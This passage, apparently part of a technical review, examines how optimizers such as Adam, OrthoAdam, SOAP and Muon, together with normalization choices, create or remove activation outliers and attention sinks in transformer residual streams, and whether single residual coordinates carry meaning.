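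3. Correct both averages for starting at zero, and compute Adam's step in the rotated basis: s̄ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).
4. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and update the weights: θ ← θ − ηs.

OrthoAdam with the identity matrix as Q is Adam, and for any fixed Q it is no more equivariant than Adam. But OrthoAdam uses different random axes for each weight matrix, so the layers have no common axes along which an outlier can build up. In this respect it resembles the independent-rotations model.

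The symmetry returns when we average over the random choice of Q. If a rotation P of the starting weights turns every gradient g into Pg, OrthoAdam works with QPg, the same numbers it would have used in the unrotated run if it had drawn QP instead of Q. When Q is uniformly random, QP is just as likely as Q, so the earlier argument that no residual coordinate should be special still applies, provided that the random rotations cover all residual coordinates.

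Kaul and colleagues suspected the step sizes because the largest weights in their Adam-trained models belonged to the outlier coordinates, for example in the rows of the write matrices that feed those coordinates. Adam must have moved these weights further than the rest. In a 130-million-parameter model, the same rows also had unusually small running averages of squared gradients. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a small average makes the step larger.

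It is not clear whether the outliers or the small squared gradients came first. The output of RMSNorm does not depend on the length of its input x, so the gradient that passes back through it has no component along x. When a single coordinate dominates x, the gradient for that coordinate is therefore close to zero. SGD then hardly changes the coordinate, but Adam can scale the small gradient up to a full-sized step. So an outlier could cause small squared gradients, which could in turn make the outlier grow further under Adam.

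### Where changing the optimizer is not enough

Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion tokens of web text. The SGD runs lasted eight times as long. Most runs used softmax-1, their modified softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing by adding 1 to the denominator:

exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

| Optimizer | Norm | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
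|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, shared gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, shared gain | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, shared gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, shared gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, shared gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, shared gain | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |
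| Adam | RMSNorm, per-coordinate gains | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 | 628.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, per-coordinate gains | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 | 648.6 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 | 514.6 |

The first five rows differ only in the optimizer and the length of the SGD runs. RMSProp has Adam's squared-gradient scaling but no momentum, and it still produced strong outliers, so the scaling alone can create them. OrthoAdam applies the same kind of scaling in random axes and brought kurtosis down to 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam. Adaptive step sizes therefore need not cause outliers when the axes are random. SGD with momentum had a kurtosis of 5.0, which is slightly unexpected because momentum is rotation-equivariant and theory predicts a value near 3.

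OrthoAdam did not have this effect with other normalization layers. With per-coordinate gains, it gave higher kurtosis than Adam did. With LayerNorm, which also has such gains, kurtosis was only somewhat lower than under Adam. This fits the theory, since per-coordinate gains break the rotational symmetry under any optimizer. Sharing a single gain is not enough under Adam either. It lowered kurtosis only from 230 to 140 in this comparison, and Elhage and colleagues saw no reduction from a similar change.

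The kurtosis of 323 with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, which stay the same when the residual stream rotates, so the network should be as rotation-invariant with ordinary softmax as with softmax-1. Any massive activations on the first token should therefore not lie along the axes.

Longer runs of the same models show which tokens have high kurtosis. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 had an average kurtosis of 446 on the first token and 20 on later tokens, so most of its remaining alignment was on the token that usually acts as the attention sink. But in a Llama-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely lowered kurtosis even on later tokens, from 170.0 with Adam to 169.5. Softmax-1 alone did not lower it on those tokens either, but the two changes together reduced it to 6.9.

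At least one assumption of the symmetry argument must have failed in these runs. One possible reason is that the rotations did not mix the residual coordinates. Mixing all the entries of a 768 × 768 weight matrix would require a 589,824 × 589,824 Q, so a practical implementation has to rotate smaller pieces. If the rotation mixes the output units of a read matrix but not its columns, Adam's scaling still acts on single residual coordinates. The ablation does not test this explanation.

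Changing the optimizer alone is therefore not enough. Every run in the table with kurtosis near 3 also had a shared gain and softmax-1.

Kaul and colleagues applied all these changes together at larger scales. Compared with the baselines, kurtosis on tokens after the first fell from 162 to 3.1 with 350 million parameters and from 352 to 3.0 with 1.4 billion, and perplexity was slightly lower. At these sizes, they trained only a baseline and the full combination, so it is unclear how much OrthoAdam contributed. Rounding the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter models to 4 bits raised perplexity by more than 3,500 in the baseline but by 0.2 in the modified model.

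Activations can be large even when their kurtosis is 3. In the modified 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest entry of a later token's vector still averaged about 132, compared with about 7,050 in the baseline. The largest entry in the modified model no longer stood out because the other entries were large too.

### Learning the axes with SOAP

Unlike OrthoAdam, SOAP takes its axes from the gradients. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that SOAP becomes exactly AdamW if its eigenvector matrices are identities. Comparing SOAP with AdamW therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the choice of basis.

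He et al. trained 130-million-parameter transformers, whose normalization layers had no learned gains, on computer code. They used AdamW and AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that stores squared-gradient averages in compressed form. They also ran both rules in Shampoo's eigenvector basis, which turns AdamW into SOAP and AdaFactor into a close relative of Shampoo. Both rules produced strong outliers when run in the native basis and far weaker ones when run in the rotated basis, where they also trained faster per step. The same pattern appeared with other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.

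Two simpler changes to Adam also reduced outliers: lowering the learning rate and raising ε in the step m̂ / (√v̂ + ε). When ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. In the 130-million-parameter models, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily lowered kurtosis, with no noticeable slowdown at values below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

He and colleagues also examined how each update changes the fourth power of the coordinates' sizes, which is the numerator of their kurtosis. Some terms in this change are proportional to the change in the activations, and others to its square. The squared terms can only increase the total, and they drove its growth when training ran without momentum. A lower learning rate, a larger ε and SOAP each made them smaller. But with momentum the proportional terms dominated, so the squared terms explain at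 best part of the growth under ordinary Adam.

### The role of normalization

Normalization affects kurtosis even when it has no preferred axes. He et al. built an "Outlier Protected" transformer block, which removes the usual normalization before attention and the MLP. To keep training stable, the block scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW. Kurtosis in the worst layer peaked at more than 1,000 in the standard model and about 20 in the model with the new block. Both models had a perplexity of 13.9.

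Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization as the cause, but they removed only the norm's dependence on the axes, whereas He and colleagues removed the norm itself. A norm without per-coordinate gains acts identically on every axis, but it can still let one direction of the stream grow very large without increasing the overall size of the next layer's input. Adam may then align that direction with an axis. He and colleagues likewise attribute extreme outliers to the combination of norms before each layer and diagonal adaptive optimizers.

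### Similar tokens and large coordinates

An identity in the paper by He and colleagues helps to show what a change of basis removes. Put the stream vectors of n tokens into the rows of a matrix X with d columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. XXᵀ then contains the inner products between tokens, and XᵀX the inner products between coordinates. The squared entries of both matrices have the same sum. The diagonal of XᵀX holds the total squared size of each coordinate, and its squared entries add up to n²d times the kurtosis, in the version that uses root-mean-square sizes. Therefore

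n²d · kurtosis + (squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = (squared entries of XXᵀ).

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens are. If every row has squared length d, it equals nd² when the tokens are all orthogonal and n²d² when they are all identical. Rotating the stream does not change it, so a rotation that lowers the kurtosis must raise the correlations among coordinates, and vice versa. For example, if all tokens have the same vector and d = 768, the kurtosis is 768 when that vector lies along one axis but about 3 when it points in a random direction, although the tokens are equally similar in both cases.

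Under AdamW, high kurtosis and high token similarity went together. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme kurtosis also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. SOAP and the Shampoo-like method made tokens more similar than AdamW and AdaFactor did, but with much lower kurtosis, and the off-diagonal entries accounted for almost all of the similarity. The non-diagonal optimizers had therefore spread what the tokens had in common over many coordinates rather than removing it. A researcher who checks coordinates one by one could easily miss such a shared component, but a method that searches for dominant directions could still find it.

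### Eight-bit accuracy and the limits of scale

He and colleagues also trained models with 125 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then rounded their weights and activations to 8 bits. The table compares runs with the same learning rate and ε. Gated attention is an earlier modification that makes it easier for attention heads to do nothing.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
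|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, with LayerNorm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP lowered kurtosis in every architecture, but two of them kept some alignment with the coordinate axes. Their kurtosis values were 5.1 and 16.7, while a randomly oriented stream would average at most about 3 on this version of the measure, even if all tokens shared a single direction. Both architectures have LayerNorm, whose per-coordinate gains also kept OrthoAdam from working. The Outlier Protected block has no norms on the stream, and with SOAP its kurtosis was close to the minimum of 1.

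The scales of up to 7 billion parameters mentioned in the study's summary apply only to the architecture experiments. The runs with 7 billion parameters used AdamW, as did those with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 with the Outlier Protected block. Raising AdamW's ε to 10⁻⁵ also kept the standard model's kurtosis below 10 but significantly slowed training. The experiments with SOAP and the Shampoo-like method used only models of about 130 million parameters, and He and colleagues left larger tests to future work.

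In *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) replaced Adam with SOAP in four image-compression networks. SOAP needed about 70% fewer steps on average to match Adam's results, and the trained networks had fewer activation outliers. This supports the general link between diagonal optimizers and outliers, but it does not isolate the role of residual coordinates because the networks include convolutional and recurrent-style designs.

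### What it costs to rotate Adam's basis

If Adam needed its native axes to train well, removing the alignment with them would make the model worse. Maes and colleagues measured a 16% slowdown for GPT-2, while Elhage and colleagues found equal losses. The results differ because the rotations in the two studies mix different sets of weights.

Elhage and colleagues mixed only residual coordinates. Such a rotation mixes the weights that feed one MLP neuron or attention dimension in a read matrix, the weights that leave one such unit in a write matrix, and the entries of one token in the embedding. Maes and colleagues' global rotation mixes weights from the whole network. To keep the computation manageable, they shuffled all the weights, divided them into blocks of 768 and rotated each block, so weights from different layers, units and tokens ended up in the same rotated coordinate. This made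 Adam's squared-gradient averages more alike, so Adam could adapt its step sizes less to different parts of the network. SGD trained equally well with and without the rotation, which rules out rounding errors as the explanation.

Maes and colleagues also rotated one type of weight matrix at a time. Rotating the embeddings slowed training the most, which they suspect is because some tokens are much more frequent than others. Rare and common tokens probably need different step sizes, and Adam can't provide them when a rotation mixes the tokens' weights. When the rotation mixed only entries belonging to the same token, the slowdown was no longer noticeable. Adam's advantage in the embeddings therefore seems to come from treating tokens differently rather than from treating residual coordinates differently.

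The two sets of experiments do not match perfectly. Rotating the value matrices in attention slowed training somewhat even when the rotation mixed only weights that feed the same output unit. Rotations among weights that leave the same input unit also slowed training. In write matrices, these rotations mix residual coordinates, but Maes and colleagues applied them to all matrices at once, including read matrices, where they mix MLP neurons. The two groups also report different quantities. A 16% slowdown can look small in a comparison of final losses, because 16% more steps late in training may lower the loss only slightly.

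Axes learned from the gradients can speed up training. *SOAP* (Vyas et al., 2025) reports that, when training with large batches, its optimizer needed over 40% fewer steps than AdamW on language models with 360 and 660 million parameters. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) compared carefully tuned optimizers and found that the Shampoo and Muon families reached Adam's loss in 66% to 83% of the steps. OrthoAdam removed outliers without training faster than Adam, so outlier removal alone does not produce these gains. SOAP takes fewer steps but needs considerably more memory than AdamW because it stores additional matrices.

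### What the runs did not measure

These experiments all measured activation size, loss, and sometimes the damage from rounding, but none tested whether a residual coordinate tracked a property of the text.

Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature, because the same ones are large for every input. That consistency is good evidence for a large constant offset, but the variation around the offset could still carry information. The argument also doesn't cover the hundreds of ordinary coordinates, any of which might have had a meaning that training in another basis would spread across many coordinates. *S2D* makes a broader claim, that the dominant directions in a model's weights are meaningful and only their extreme magnitudes are artifacts. The training experiments it cites support the claim about magnitudes.

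Two models can predict text equally well even if one stores the past tense in a single coordinate and the other spreads it over several hundred, so equal loss does not show whether the optimizer changed how properties align with coordinates. A direct test would be to train matched models with Adam and with an equivariant optimizer, then check in each model whether single coordinates track known properties better than random directions do.

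## Outlier-free pretraining with Muon at 1.4 billion parameters

Two suitable models for this test already exist. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of 1.4-billion-parameter language models on a trillion tokens each, one with Adam and one with a recipe called OSP, which combines Muon with two changes to the architecture. The Adam model developed extreme outliers, while the OSP model stayed almost free of them. Muon without the architectural changes reduces outliers very little.

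### What each part of the recipe does

Muon trains the hidden matrices. Park and colleagues preferred it to Shampoo and SOAP because it was more efficient. On their hardware, Muon processed tokens at 97.9% of Adam's speed, compared with 75.5% for Shampoo. SOAP's training program took at least three hours to compile. Muon also needs a third less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two.

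The normalization layers have a single shared gain γ:

SSNorm(x) = γ x / ‖x‖.

Like OrthoAdam, Muon needs this change because per-coordinate gains break the symmetry under any optimizer. The researchers first tried norms with a fixed scale, but one setting shrank the activations enough to slow early training, and another made later training unstable. A single learned scale avoids both problems.

Adam still trains the embedding and unembedding matrices. Using Muon there would have slowed training by another 6%, and earlier work had found that these matrices converge better with Adam. To keep Adam's axes out of the residual stream, OSP places a learned square matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding.

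The symmetry argument shows why this works. Write e for a token's row in the embedding matrix and P for the learned projection, so the stream starts at x = Pe. Rotating the stream by Q replaces P by QP and leaves the embedding matrix unchanged. If g is the loss gradient at x, the gradient that reaches e is Pᵀg. In the rotated run it is

(QP)ᵀ(Qg) = PᵀQᵀQg = Pᵀg.

Adam receives the same gradients in both runs, so it takes the same steps. It can still build up large values along the axes of the embedding matrix, but axis k of that matrix enters the stream along column k of P. P starts as an orthogonal matrix, and choosing it at random makes that column a random direction. Muon's updates to P are equivariant, so they preserve the symmetry of the stream. Multiplying P into the embedding matrix after training gives a model with the usual layout.

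With all its parts, OSP should therefore meet the conditions for a residual stream without special coordinates, up to small details of initialization.

### The 100-billion-token ablation

Park and colleagues trained six versions of the model on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, and average accuracy over ten benchmarks. The 4-bit column shows average accuracy after simple rounding of weights, activations, and stored keys and values.

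| Optimizer | Norm gains | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy | Accuracy in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | per coordinate | no | 1818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | per coordinate | no | 1575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon throughout | per coordinate | no | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | per coordinate | yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
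| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | shared | no | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings (full OSP) | shared | yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Switching the hidden matrices from Adam to Muon lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Two sources of alignment remained, Adam's axes in the embeddings and the per-coordinate gains. Using Muon throughout or adding the embedding projection deals with the first but not the second, while the shared gain removes the second but not the first. The full recipe removes both, and it is the only version with kurtosis near zero. The same pattern holds throughout training, which led the researchers to suggest that an outlier that forms anywhere in the network spreads to the rest of it.

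A kurtosis of 66.69 is small only compared with the Adam model's. In a vector of width 2,048, roughly the width of these models, a single coordinate about 21 times the typical size of the others could produce it. For the Adam model's kurtosis, that coordinate would have to be about 180 times the typical size.

These conversions assume that the researchers computed kurtosis separately for each token, but their formula doesn't specify this. The researchers also give no values after a random rotation for comparison.

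The full recipe worked with ordinary softmax, as theory predicts, but OrthoAdam also needed softmax-1. This makes it more likely that something other than softmax broke the symmetry in the OrthoAdam runs.

Two informative combinations are missing. A run with Adam, a shared gain and the projection would show how much Muon contributes. The best available substitute is the shared-gain Adam model of Kaul and colleagues, which still had a kurtosis of 140. In theory, a run with Muon throughout and a shared gain should also have a kurtosis near zero without the projection.

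The Adam baseline may also have larger outliers than a typical Adam model. Park and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.005, and He and colleagues found that lowering Adam's learning rate reduces outliers. This does not affect the comparison among the five Muon runs.

### One trillion tokens

The practical aim was a model that stays accurate after 4-bit rounding. OSP kept kurtosis low throughout the trillion-token run and slowed training by about 2%. After rounding, the OSP model averaged 35.7 on the ten benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 26.5. Several of the Adam model's multiple-choice scores were close to guessing. Without rounding, the Adam model scored slightly higher, 45.9 to 44.4.

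Removing outliers did not prevent all the damage from rounding. Rounding lowered the OSP model's score by 8.7 points when the model was trained on a trillion tokens, compared with 3.9 points when it was trained on 100 billion.

Rotating the Adam model's activations after training also fixes most of its problem with 4-bit quantization. Simple 4-bit rounding raised its WikiText perplexity to about 14,500. With SpinQuant, a method that learns rotations for a trained network, its 4-bit perplexity was 14.9, close to the OSP model's 13.7 with the same method. Since rotation only moves large directions off the axes, the Adam model failed in 4 bits mainly because its large values were aligned with single coordinates. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether the two models compute different things.

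### Attention sinks without massive activations

The finding most directly relevant to interpretability concerns attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Many heads therefore attend mostly to one uninformative token, called a sink. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that heads do this by pushing the logits (the scores before softmax) of all other tokens far below zero, which produces extreme activations as a by-product. If this fully explained sinks, a model without extreme activations should have few of them.

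Park and colleagues marked every activation more than six standard deviations from the mean. The Adam model had massive activations on delimiters and similar tokens, while the OSP model had none in any component they examined. They then used a fixed threshold to identify heads that concentrate their attention on the first tokens, and found many in the OSP model too.

In those heads, the Adam model had very large values in a few query and key coordinates, and negative logits for most tokens. The OSP model's large values were spread over many query and key coordinates, and its logits were more evenly balanced between the sink and the other tokens.

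Both can produce a sink because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax attention weights unchanged. In a head attending to 1,000 tokens, a sink with a logit of 0 receives about 96% of the attention if the other 999 tokens have logits of −10. It receives the same share if its logit is 10 and the others are 0. Park and colleagues suggest that models form sinks by giving the other tokens strongly negative logits when training already favours large values in a few coordinates.

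The spread over query and key coordinates is probably more than a change of axes. Llama-style models encode position by rotating fixed pairs of these coordinates, each pair at its own speed, so a general rotation inside a head would change its attention scores. A head that uses many pairs combines many speeds, so its scores can depend on distance differently from those of a head that uses few. Nobody has tested whether this affects what the heads do.

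Park and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. It compares one pair of models that differ in all three parts of the recipe, so it does not show which part changed the logits. One example is still enough to support the central observation that a model can have attention sinks without massive activations.

A coordinate-wise threshold could still miss a very long vector whose length is spread evenly over the axes. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) instead measures the length of the whole vector, which does not depend on the axes. It describes a model with a strong sink on the first token but much shorter vectors than usual, and concludes that sinks do not require outliers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, nevertheless lists OSP among the methods that can eliminate sinks at their source, although the OSP paper itself reports that sinks remain.

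In some models, the outlier and the sink do occur together. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces one coordinate through a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which most layers use linear attention, which takes less compute than full attention. The layer just before a full-attention layer writes an extreme value into this coordinate at one token. That token becomes the main sink in the full-attention layer, which then writes a value of the opposite sign that largely cancels the outlier.

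Measuring attention weights directly reveals the sinks in both models. Searching for spikes in a fixed coordinate would miss the sinks in the OSP model, which has no such spikes. Someone who studied only a model with these spikes could reasonably conclude that sinks work through them. An outlier can help locate a mechanism in one network, but a description of the mechanism should not depend on the outlier without an intervention that tests the link.

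Whether outliers have a function is disputed. Liang (2026), in *TWEO*, separately varied the trained weights, the embeddings and the input text of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and argues that extreme outliers are artifacts of training that do not depend on the data. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help the model rescale its activations, because a norm divides every entry by a measure of their overall size, so one huge entry shrinks all the others. In a 24-billion-parameter model, adding a learned gate to the norm that can do this shrinking kept activations small throughout training. The two views are compatible, because the network can still rely on a value that is the same for every text. Such a constant could do the same job in any direction, so even if an outlier has a function, that does not give its coordinate a meaning.

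### Muon in production models

Muon became common in large models in 2025 and 2026. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 1-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most parts of two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as also trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later 552-billion-parameter model, cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as confirmation that applying Muon separately to each attention head helps. *Motif 3* (2026) also names Muon as its main optimizer.

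The DeepSeek reports give enough detail for a comparison with OSP.

| Part of the model | OSP | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden matrices | Muon | Muon | Muon, separately per head for queries and keys |
| Norm gains | one shared number | RMSNorm weights, trained with AdamW | RMSNorm weights, trained with AdamW |
| Embeddings and unembedding | Adam, behind learned projections | AdamW | momentum with row and column balancing |

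RMSNorm weights normally include one gain per coordinate, so DeepSeek-V4 has both features that OSP changes. The closest run in the ablation used Muon and had a kurtosis of 1575.12. Applying Muon to each head separately makes no difference to the residual coordinates, because each head's matrix still takes all of them as input and its update is still equivariant on the input side.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash no longer uses Adam for the embeddings, but the new method still depends on the axes of the residual stream. The new method alternately rescales the rows and columns of the update until all rows are about the same size and so are all columns. Each column corresponds to one residual coordinate, so every coordinate gets an update of similar size. This might discourage outliers, but the report does not test this.

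The evidence is less direct for Kimi K2 and the GLM models. *MuonIO* (2026) names Kimi K2 among the large models that use Muon and notes that standard implementations leave the embeddings and the output head to AdamW. These models probably have both sources of alignment: AdamW on the embeddings and output head, and the usual per-coordinate gains.

A model trained with Muon can therefore still have a privileged basis. In the ablation, the parts that Muon does not train were enough to produce very large outliers.

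### Have the outliers of these models been measured?

No published study appears to have measured kurtosis or outlier coordinates in the residual streams of Kimi K2, Kimi K3, GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V4. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports large values at fixed coordinates in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained V3 before it switched to Muon, so the V3 result does not show whether models trained with Muon have these outliers.

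The technical reports also use the terms "outliers" and "extreme values" for several other things. In DeepSeek-V4, sudden jumps in the training loss consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, where each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. The developers suppressed the outliers by limiting the values inside those MLPs to about 10, which constrains MLP neurons rather than residual coordinates.

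The closest to a relevant measurement comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the largest value observed in the compressed key-value vectors during training was around 10. These vectors have 512 entries and a length of at most about 22.6, so a single entry sometimes held about a fifth of the squared length. That is well short of one entry completely dominating the vector, but the figure is a maximum over an enormous number of tokens, and it was not measured in the residual stream.

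Kimi K2 and Motif 3 report a different problem, attention logits that grow too large under Muon. Both rescale the query and key matrices of a head when this happens. Motif 3, for example, checked every ten steps and used a threshold of 100 for most of its training. An English translation of posts at kexue.fm, a Chinese machine-learning blog, calls exploding logits an indicator of outliers and gives a simple bound:

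|qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖.

Normalization limits the lengths of the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, so exploding logits point to growing spectral norms of the weight matrices. Rotating the residual stream changes none of these quantities. A model can therefore have either exploding logits or outlier coordinates without the other.

DeepSeek-V4 also adds a learned number to each head's softmax denominator, which generalizes softmax-1. Like the softmax-1 models of Kaul and colleagues, it might therefore have weak sinks but still outliers on later tokens.

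*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) directly compared activation kurtosis after fine-tuning with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Muon gave lower values on four, slightly higher values on two, and about the same on two. This fits the ablation, in which Muon alone made little difference, although a short fine-tuning run may also be unable to undo alignment from pretraining.

The missing measurements would be easy to make, because computing kurtosis before and after a random rotation only requires running the model on some text. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and of K3.1 Pro in November, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are also public.

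### The public checkpoints

Park and colleagues have also published their models. The model card for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* lists both trillion-token models and all six from the ablation, all of them base models. The research group's page also has a seventh 100-billion-token model, dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm*, which was trained with Shampoo and a shared gain and is not in the paper's ablation.

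These checkpoints provide the matched models needed to test directly whether individual coordinates carry meaning. In theory, the OSP model's native coordinates should track properties of the text, such as tense, no better than randomly rotated ones. If the Adam model's native coordinates did better than rotated ones, that would be evidence that they carry meaning as well as differing in size. The ablation models could then show whether that meaning disappears when the embedding alignment is removed, when the norm gains are removed, or only when both are.

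No published interpretability study appears to have used the checkpoints in this way. Each configuration has only one training run, so small differences between models could be due to chance. This is less of a problem when comparing native and rotated coordinates within a single model, because both scores come from the same weights.

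## What single units reveal in trained models

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares native and rotated coordinates in 12 ordinary language models. Native residual coordinates matched other models, human brain responses and linguistic features slightly better than randomly rotated coordinates did. Single coordinates in ordinary models therefore seem to carry a small amount of meaning that a different optimizer could remove. The Outlier-Safe checkpoints have not yet been tested this way. MLP neurons differ from residual coordinates because the network's function depends on their axes whichever optimizer trains it.

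### Matching one coordinate at a time

The 12 models were four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The largest had 3 billion parameters. Mamba uses a recurrent state instead of attention, so it is not a transformer, but it also has a residual stream.

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the residual stream after every layer and averaged it over the tokens. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the vectors at these positions were far longer than the others in most models. Massive activations should therefore have little influence on the results.

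Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each residual coordinate, and let Y hold the target of the comparison. On a training set of texts, the researchers paired each column of Y with the single column of X that correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They then measured each pair's correlation on held-out texts and averaged the results over the columns of Y. They needed held-out texts because, with hundreds of columns to choose from, some will correlate strongly with a column of Y on the training texts by chance.

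They repeated this with XQ in place of X, for ten random rotations Q. Rotation preserves the distances between texts, so a method that uses only distances gives the same result for X and XQ. The matching score can change because it is computed one column at a time. They then used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score, to estimate the best score possible with any set of axes.

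If the native score equals the random one, the axes are arbitrary. If it equals the best achievable score, de Varda and colleagues call the axes canonical. "Partially canonical" means that the native score lies between the two. It doesn't mean that a certain share of the coordinates is meaningful, since a few well-aligned coordinates could give the same average as slight alignment in all of them.

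When the target Y comes from another language model, a high score shows that the same response patterns recur in separately trained networks, whatever those patterns mean. Coordinate 40 in one model may match coordinate 611 in the other. When Y is a linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a match indicates something about what the coordinate represents.

### The size of the gap

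The table shows how much higher the average correlation was in native coordinates than after a random rotation.

| Target | Native minus rotated | Cases with a higher native score |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
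| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of how strongly words relate to six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words' emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The average correlation between models was 0.27 in native coordinates and 0.25 after rotation, so one coordinate explains about 7% of its partner's variance before rotation and about 6% after. Most of the agreement between models therefore does not depend on the axes. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their correlation by about as much as it did for other pairs.

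The brain data are fMRI recordings from language areas, made while people read sentences. The correlations fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (a relative drop of 17%) and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (27%). They were very low to begin with, partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable fifth of the measured brain locations, responses correlated only at about 0.1 between two sessions.

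The effect's consistent direction is far more impressive than its size. All 12 models agree, which gives p = 0.0005, the lowest value the statistical test can return for 12 cases. However, the models are not fully independent, since seven are either GPT-2 or Mamba, and every comparison between models involves the same Pythia model. The effect is very probably real in these models, but the evidence is weaker than 12 independent confirmations would be.

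The best rotation did much better than the native axes on the linguistic features, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78 depending on the task. This is less surprising given that, for a single feature, the best rotation only has to turn one axis towards the direction that predicts the feature best, which makes it similar to a linear probe. One shared rotation did equally well on all 16 tasks, but these tasks have only 23 target columns in total, and the models have hundreds of axes. On the brain data, the native axes came closer to the ceiling. With all the language areas included, they scored about a third of the way from the random score to the best one.

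Differences in scale between coordinates could produce a gap even if no coordinate had any meaning. Suppose that one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation 50 times that of each of the others. After a random rotation, this coordinate supplies about three quarters of the variance of a typical column, so the columns resemble each other and there are fewer distinct patterns to match. Standardizing the coordinates prevents this only if it is done before the rotation. De Varda and colleagues standardized each column, apparently before the rotation, although they don't state the order outright.

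They also fitted regressions that predict each linguistic feature from all the coordinates, and computed the kurtosis of the regression weights. In every model, the weights had heavier tails in native coordinates than after random rotations, so a regression can rely more on a few native coordinates. The researchers suggest that this concentration may reduce interference between features, but they did not test whether it does. The regressions are not part of the network, so their weights do not show that the network itself reads the feature from those few coordinates.

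A person who inspects a single native coordinate therefore learns slightly more about a known property than they would from a random direction, but much less than from a direction chosen for that property.

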